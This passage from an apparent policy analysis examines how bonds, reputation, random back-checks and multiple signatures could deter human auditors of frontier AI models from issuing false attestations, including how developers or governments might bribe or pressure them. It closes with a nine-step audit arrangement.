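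*AME* gives the clearest estimate of what reputation adds to a stake. It models suppliers of computing power, not auditors. A supplier can save money by skipping work, but the system rechecks a random share of results, and a supplier that fails a check loses its payment and its stake. If skipping the work saves 48% of the payment and the system checks 10% of results, the stake has to be at least 3.8 times the payment. The paper recommends seven times to allow for uncertainty, which would be $2.1–4.2 million for an AAL-1 audit. If the system checked fewer than 5% of results, even a stake of 15 times the payment could not make honest work more profitable than skipping it in 99% of simulated cases.

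The paper then reports a simulation of 100 suppliers that learned from experience over 500 rounds. With stakes and 10% checking, they ended up honest 89.1% of the time. Adding reputation raised this to 95.7%, about the same improvement as raising the checking rate to 14%. Checking everything, with full slashing, produced honesty 98.8% of the time. Real auditors may respond quite differently, but the result supports using bonds and reputation together.

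### When a vote decides who was honest

All these protocols need to establish the truth before they take anyone's stake. In EigenAI and AME, a checker can do this by repeating the calculation. EigenAI fixes the software, the type of chip and every random choice, so an honest rerun should produce the same output, byte for byte. When a challenger disputes a result, a committee of verifiers reruns it, and the operator loses its stake unless about two-thirds of the votes confirm the original output. Every output matched in 10,000 test runs on one type of chip, but none matched when the researchers compared two different types.

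Back-checkers could rerun some of the tests in an AI audit this way, but not its broader judgements about risk.

SIGIL relies on a majority vote where no such check exists. Its analysis assumes that honest auditors hold most of the voting power and that their verdict is correct. Huang and colleagues' 2025 payoff design similarly assumes that the system can identify the correct votes. In the 2026 version, the system was 72.4% accurate in tests, better than the alternatives compared but far too low to treat every verdict as correct.

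An honest auditor who notices something the others missed can lose money under majority rule. Suppose three of five SIGIL auditors with equal reputations approve a dangerous add-on and two correctly object. With the simulation's amounts, each objector immediately loses 1.12 credits. If a later review proves them right, the three who approved lose 1.12 credits each. The two objectors split 40% of the total, receiving 0.67 credits each, while 30% goes to the whistleblower and 30% to a common fund. Each objector has still lost 0.45 credits overall, only slightly less than the 0.56 lost by each auditor who approved the add-on, after counting the approvers' original reward. The objectors also gain some reputation.

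An auditor who expects to be outvoted therefore has a reason to go along with the others. If the other four are sure to approve, an auditor who objects loses 1.12 credits, while one who approves earns 0.56. Leaving reputation aside, objecting is worthwhile only if a later review has at least a 58% chance of overturning the decision. Few auditors could be that confident, especially about a subtle fault their colleagues had missed.

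Keeping votes secret until everyone has voted, as in Huang and colleagues' system, stops auditors from copying each other, but they can still guess how the others will vote. Auditors who use the same tools will often guess correctly, and sharing tools also makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

For AI audits, a vote could reasonably decide whether to review an attestation again or freeze a bond during an investigation, but it should not be used to find an auditor dishonest. An auditor who disagreed with four colleagues and wrote down why has given relying parties useful information, and should keep its bond even if it turns out to be wrong.

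## Combining the deterrents for a high-assurance attestation

With both the re-entry cost K and the bond B included, the deterrence condition is

G ≤ p·(min(s·V, K) + B)

Suppose the example auditor, with $3.6 million of rent to lose (s·V), posts a $2 million bond and faces a 30% chance of discovery (p). A lie then has an expected cost of $1.68 million. That figure drops if any one part of the system fails:

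| What goes wrong | Expected loss from one lie |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $1.68 million |
| The auditor has no bond | $1.08 million |
| The auditor can start again under a new name for $1.6 million | $1.08 million |
| News of the exposure costs it only a quarter of the usual rent | $0.87 million |
| The chance of discovery falls to 10% | $0.56 million |

A low probability of discovery, p, weakens deterrence the most here because p multiplies every penalty. Doubling p would add $1.68 million to the expected loss, compared with $0.6 million from doubling the bond.

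The other parts also depend on each other. If an auditor can change its name for $1.6 million, a better public record adds nothing once news of a lie would cost the auditor more than that. If few clients hear the news, the auditor can keep its name, so a long apprenticeship for newcomers doesn't affect it. The bond works regardless of what clients know or what the auditor calls itself, but someone still has to prove the lie.

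### Which claims a bond or a reputation can back

*A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* defines a "deterrence ratio", which is the gain from cheating divided by the detection gap. The detection gap is the difference between a cheater's and an honest participant's chances of failing a check. Cheating is not profitable if the lost collateral plus the discounted loss of future income is at least as large as the ratio. If the example auditor has a 30% chance of exposure after a lie and a 5% chance after an honest report, the ratio for a lie that gains it $1 million is $4 million. Its reputation and $2 million bond together cover that amount.

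The model is about people who supply a network with things like data storage or wireless coverage, and it assumes that whoever checks them reports truthfully. It therefore applies to auditors only if the back-checkers are honest, or at least much harder to corrupt than the auditors.

The framework sorts cases by what has to cover the ratio. Sometimes collateral is enough. Sometimes collateral covers part and future income covers the rest. In the hardest cases nobody could post enough collateral, and almost everything rests on reputation. With invented numbers, three claims from an AI audit might look like this:

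| Claim | Chance of failing a check if the auditor lied | Chance if it was honest | Loss needed to deter a $1 million lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| The saved model scored 61% on this test | 91% | 1% | $1.1 million |
| No single employee can copy the model | 30% | 5% | $4 million |
| The company has a healthy safety culture | 22% | 20% | $50 million |

A modest bond could back the test score, provided a back-checker can repeat the test exactly. The framework puts AI computation in its hardest group because a cheaper model's output can pass for the claimed model's when a checker only samples it. But exact reruns of the kind EigenAI uses move AI computation to the easiest group.

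The security control belongs in the middle, since an inspector sees it only at the time and place of the inspection. The framework's example of a middle case is proof of physical location, which colluding witnesses can fake. In that example, the ratio is 20 units and the largest permitted stake is 10, so future income has to cover the other 10. A supplier in good standing must therefore earn about 10.5 units more per period than one on probation, slightly over 10 because the loss comes a period late. The paper suggests choosing witnesses at random, and an overseer could similarly send inspectors at random times.

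The example auditor's $5.6 million stake is too small to deter it from lying about safety culture, which would take $50 million. If a dishonest attestation were no more likely than an honest one to fail the check, no stake or reward would deter lying. The framework includes a proof of this for pass-or-fail checks. An auditor could instead attest to narrower facts, such as how many employees it interviewed and whether managers answered safety complaints on time. It could still give its opinion of the culture, but relying parties shouldn't treat a bond as backing for that opinion.

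If one report contains all three claims, the claim that is hardest to check determines the ratio, because a dishonest auditor will lie about that one. A bond sized for the test score therefore gives false assurance about the other two.

The model also shows a problem with apprenticeships. Using the numbers in its location example, a participant starting four equally paid stages of probation has about a quarter less to lose by failing a check than one facing a single stage, because promotion to the next stage brings no immediate benefit. Apprentices on flat pay for four years would be in much the same position. An early pay rise would give them more to lose, but it would also mean that an auditor caught being dishonest would lose less by starting again as an apprentice.

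### The price of a false attestation

The expected loss from lying is also the smallest payment that a purely selfish auditor should accept for a false report. Without counting wrongful accusations, that minimum is $1.68 million for the example auditor with its $2 million bond.

Suppose three such auditors must sign, and exposing one exposes all of them. If their chances of discovery are independent, the lie goes undetected only when all three escape, which happens 0.7³ or 34.3% of the time. This raises the probability of discovery to 0.657. Each auditor should then want at least $3.68 million, for a total of about $11 million. Three signatures cost more than six times as much as one because each auditor also bears the risk that one of the others gets caught.

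The result depends heavily on the independence assumption. If the only proof against all three auditors is one file held by the developer, p stays at 30% and the total price is about $5 million. Ghanem and Al-Bander show that adding auditors can never reduce the chance of missing a fault below the chance that something they share makes them all miss it. The same reasoning applies to lies. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the evidence against everyone disappears, and that otherwise each auditor has a 50% chance of escaping. Each auditor still has a 30% chance of being discovered, but the chance of discovering at least one of the three is now 52.5%, and the total price is $8.8 million. Adding more auditors could not raise p above 60%.

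Punishing all three auditors automatically would also be a mistake. If each honest auditor has a 5% chance of a wrongful finding against it, and one finding ruins all three, each faces a 14% risk of ruin. That is an expected loss of about $0.8 million per report, more than the fee for a basic audit. Exposing one signer should instead trigger an investigation of the other two. Some investigations would fail, so 0.657 is an upper limit.

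Requiring several signatures may help most by making it less likely that every auditor can be bribed, a benefit that the price of the bribes doesn't reflect. Suppose half of all auditors would refuse a bribe of any size. A developer that picks its own auditor can look for one who would accept, but if three auditors are assigned at random, the chance that all three would accept is only about one in eight. The developer also has to make three offers, and any auditor who refuses can report it.

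### What a release delay is worth to a developer

An auditor that refuses to sign could delay a release, so the value of avoiding that delay gives some idea of what a developer might pay for a signature. Revenue is a rough guide to that value. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) cites media reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, about $183 million a day, Anthropic takes in the $11 million price of three signatures in under an hour and a half.

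Delaying a model would cost a developer only part of its revenue, since its older models would keep selling. But Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that releasing more capable models is essential to attracting customers and growing revenue (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, 2026). Its revenue grew by $5.2 billion between the second quarter and the third. If growth continued at that pace but ran six weeks late, revenue would be about $2.4 billion lower per quarter. If only a tenth of that growth depended on the delayed model, the loss would still be about $240 million in a single quarter.

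An older figure for OpenAI supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* (2026) puts the company's revenue from August to December 2025, while GPT-5 was its main model, at $6 billion and the computing cost of serving users at $4 billion. The remaining $2 billion comes to more than $90 million a week, before other costs.

Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, argues that developers recoup much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. "Every week of delay" shortens that period, he wrote in a piece quoted by Willison (2026). Ball has an interest in the matter because he was leaving a think tank for OpenAI around that time, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

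Investors don't always see a delay as costly. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next models by at least six weeks to improve their security and alignment. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks and may have risen for other reasons. Investors might also react differently to a delay forced by an auditor who thought the model was unsafe.

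Even so, auditors probably can't post bonds large enough to make bribery too expensive for a leading developer. To raise the cost of bribing three auditors to sign to $240 million, each auditor would need about $122 million at stake, including a bond of roughly $118 million. At a carrying cost of 8%, the bond would cost each firm over $9 million a year.

Threatening the developer would be more practical. If exposing a bribe would cost the developer $1 billion in fines and lost customers, a 65.7% chance of exposure means an expected loss of $657 million, well above the $240 million it hoped to save. Leading developers, unlike most auditors, have $1 billion to lose.

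A regulator could also make the false report less valuable by allowing a limited release when auditors refuse to sign. The White House sought a limited release for a different reason in June 2026, when it asked OpenAI to restrict its next model to government-approved users, according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*. If a limited release preserved half the sales at stake, the gain from lying would fall to $120 million. Ball doubts that such releases preserve much, because nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve a hundred approved companies.

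### States, threats and convictions

A government can usually pay an auditor more than a company can, but it can often apply pressure without paying. Earlier in 2026 the White House intervened in the release of Anthropic's Mythos model without any specific legal authority to block it. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, but the government could threaten to worsen an already poor relationship. The article describes some government control as reasonable given what the model could do. Still, if an informal threat can influence one of the world's most valuable AI companies, it could also influence an auditor with 50 employees.

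Let T be the harm that an auditor expects if it refuses to lie. Lying is in the auditor's interest whenever G + T exceeds the expected loss from lying. A government that credibly threatens $10 million of harm can get a false report from the example auditor without spending anything, because it only has to carry out the threat if the auditor refuses. Threats of prison or violence can't sensibly be given a dollar value.

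A bond can make this worse if the government's own courts decide whether it is forfeited, because the $2 million then becomes part of T. For an agreement between rival states, a third party that neither controls should hold the money and judge the case.

A government can also weaken the other deterrents. It might destroy evidence, jail a whistleblower, or give an exposed auditor a comfortable job.

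Some people would lie without any payment or threat. Amodei wrote in his November essay that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". An auditor who held that view very strongly might hide a fault to avoid slowing down their own country. Another, convinced that the next model could kill everyone, might invent a fault to stop it. Either auditor might accept losing $5.6 million, and an investigator would have no bribe to trace. Exposure might even make the auditor a hero among the people whose opinion they care about, in which case s is close to zero. The bond would still deter people with weak convictions, but a relying party can't tell who they are.

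Extra signatures add little protection if one government can threaten all the signers or if they share the same loyalties. Signers from both rival countries and a neutral one would be harder to pressure together. But if every signature is necessary, either rival can block an attestation by inventing a violation, so a signer who refuses should have to point to evidence that the neutral signer can check. Brundage and colleagues expect that audits at AAL-4, the highest assurance level, may need auditors who come from several jurisdictions and have security clearances. A government could deny clearances to auditors it can't control.

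### Where other checks must carry the weight

At AAL-1 and AAL-2, the threat of losing money and reputation could deter much of the dishonesty among auditors, if someone re-examined a reasonable share of the reports. But the level of an audit doesn't determine how much a false attestation is worth. If a regulator let a developer release a major model based on an AAL-1 attestation, a false one could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

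The deterrents can support AAL-3's assumption that at least one auditor is honest. At this level, Brundage and colleagues also add payment by someone other than the developer and an oversight body that sees the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself. But they say a very sceptical party would not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes are very high.

At AAL-4, the evidence must convince even someone who thinks the auditor is lying. If secure hardware signed a record of every large training run, experts from each government could check the signatures themselves, and the auditor's honesty about those records would hardly matter. Reputation and bonds would then be needed only for the parts of the audit that nobody else could check.

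Ghanem and Al-Bander combine these safeguards by grading an audit separately, from 0 to 3, on who controls the auditor, how much the auditor's AI tools have in common with the audited system, and who could have falsified the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so an audit by an auditor appointed by a regulator would still get 0 if the auditor used the developer's own model and relied on the system's account of itself.

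The paper applies the rule to an AI agent that checks invoices. In most fault categories, an outside firm that uses the same family of models as the agent finds and reports only 8.9% of the faults the agent missed. With different tools and hardware-backed records, the figure is at least 77% in every category, and it rises to at least 86% if a third party appoints and pays the firm. These numbers are calculated from the paper's assumptions, not measured. One assumption is that a firm paid by the company it audits reports 90% of what it finds, which would be far too high if the company had bribed the firm.

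Anyone who compromises a secure chip can forge its records. A state might be able to do that, which is one reason AAL-4 includes taking sample chips apart to look for tampering. Even with perfect records, someone still has to judge whether a model's risks are acceptable, and the parties to an agreement should probably see each auditor's reasoning instead of a single verdict.

### A complete arrangement

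Suppose a regulator allows wide release of a new model only after auditors attest that the developer has disclosed every training run above an agreed size and that two specified safeguards work. This arrangement is meant to deter a rich developer, not a hostile state, and some of the technology it needs is not ready.

1. An oversight body checks who owns each auditing firm and who leads its work. New lead auditors complete an apprenticeship, and each firm puts $2 million of its own money in escrow. A patient buyer could still take over an approved firm through people who appear unconnected to the developer.

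2. The body picks three firms at random and pays them from a levy on developers. It also maps who pays, hosts and can give instructions to each party, as Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend. While there are only a handful of qualified firms, the developer can try to befriend all of them in advance.

3. Before seeing any results, the firms file their tests and criteria with the body, along with a list of the AI tools they will use. If a firm won't disclose a tool, the body assumes that the tool shares the developer's weaknesses. The plan may simply omit the test that would have found the problem.

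4. The developer's hardware signs records of how its chips are used, and copies go automatically to an archive outside the developer's control. Each record states whether it is complete and what it leaves out. If the developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditors assume the worst. Chips that nobody knows about are the main danger here, because they leave no records.

5. The teams reach their conclusions separately and then compare them. A named person signs for each firm, since an AI system has no career or bond to lose. Anyone who disagrees publishes their reasons. Three teams that trust the same faulty tool can still agree on the same wrong answer.

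6. With three signatures, the regulator allows a wide release. Without them, it allows a limited one at most. The attestation lists each claim separately and lapses if the system changes in an important way. The regulator may be the easiest target at this point, with a launch date approaching and politicians asking about the delay.

7. Over the following months, other auditors repeat a random share of the work, without the developer or the original firms knowing who they are. The body also plants faults and pays for evidence from insiders. In so small a field, the back-checkers may be friends of the people they check, or may guess that their own work is next.

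8. If a back-check suggests dishonesty, an independent tribunal decides whether the auditor knew that its statement was false. A guilty firm loses its bond, the people responsible lose their right to practise, and the public record shows why. The developer pays a much larger penalty if it took part. The tribunal may hesitate to disqualify one of the few firms able to do the work.

9. A firm that leaves the trade gets its bond back five years after its last report, if no investigation is open. The archive keeps the evidence at least as long. If someone proves a lie in the sixth year, the firm's owners keep the $2 million, and those who have retired have little else to lose.
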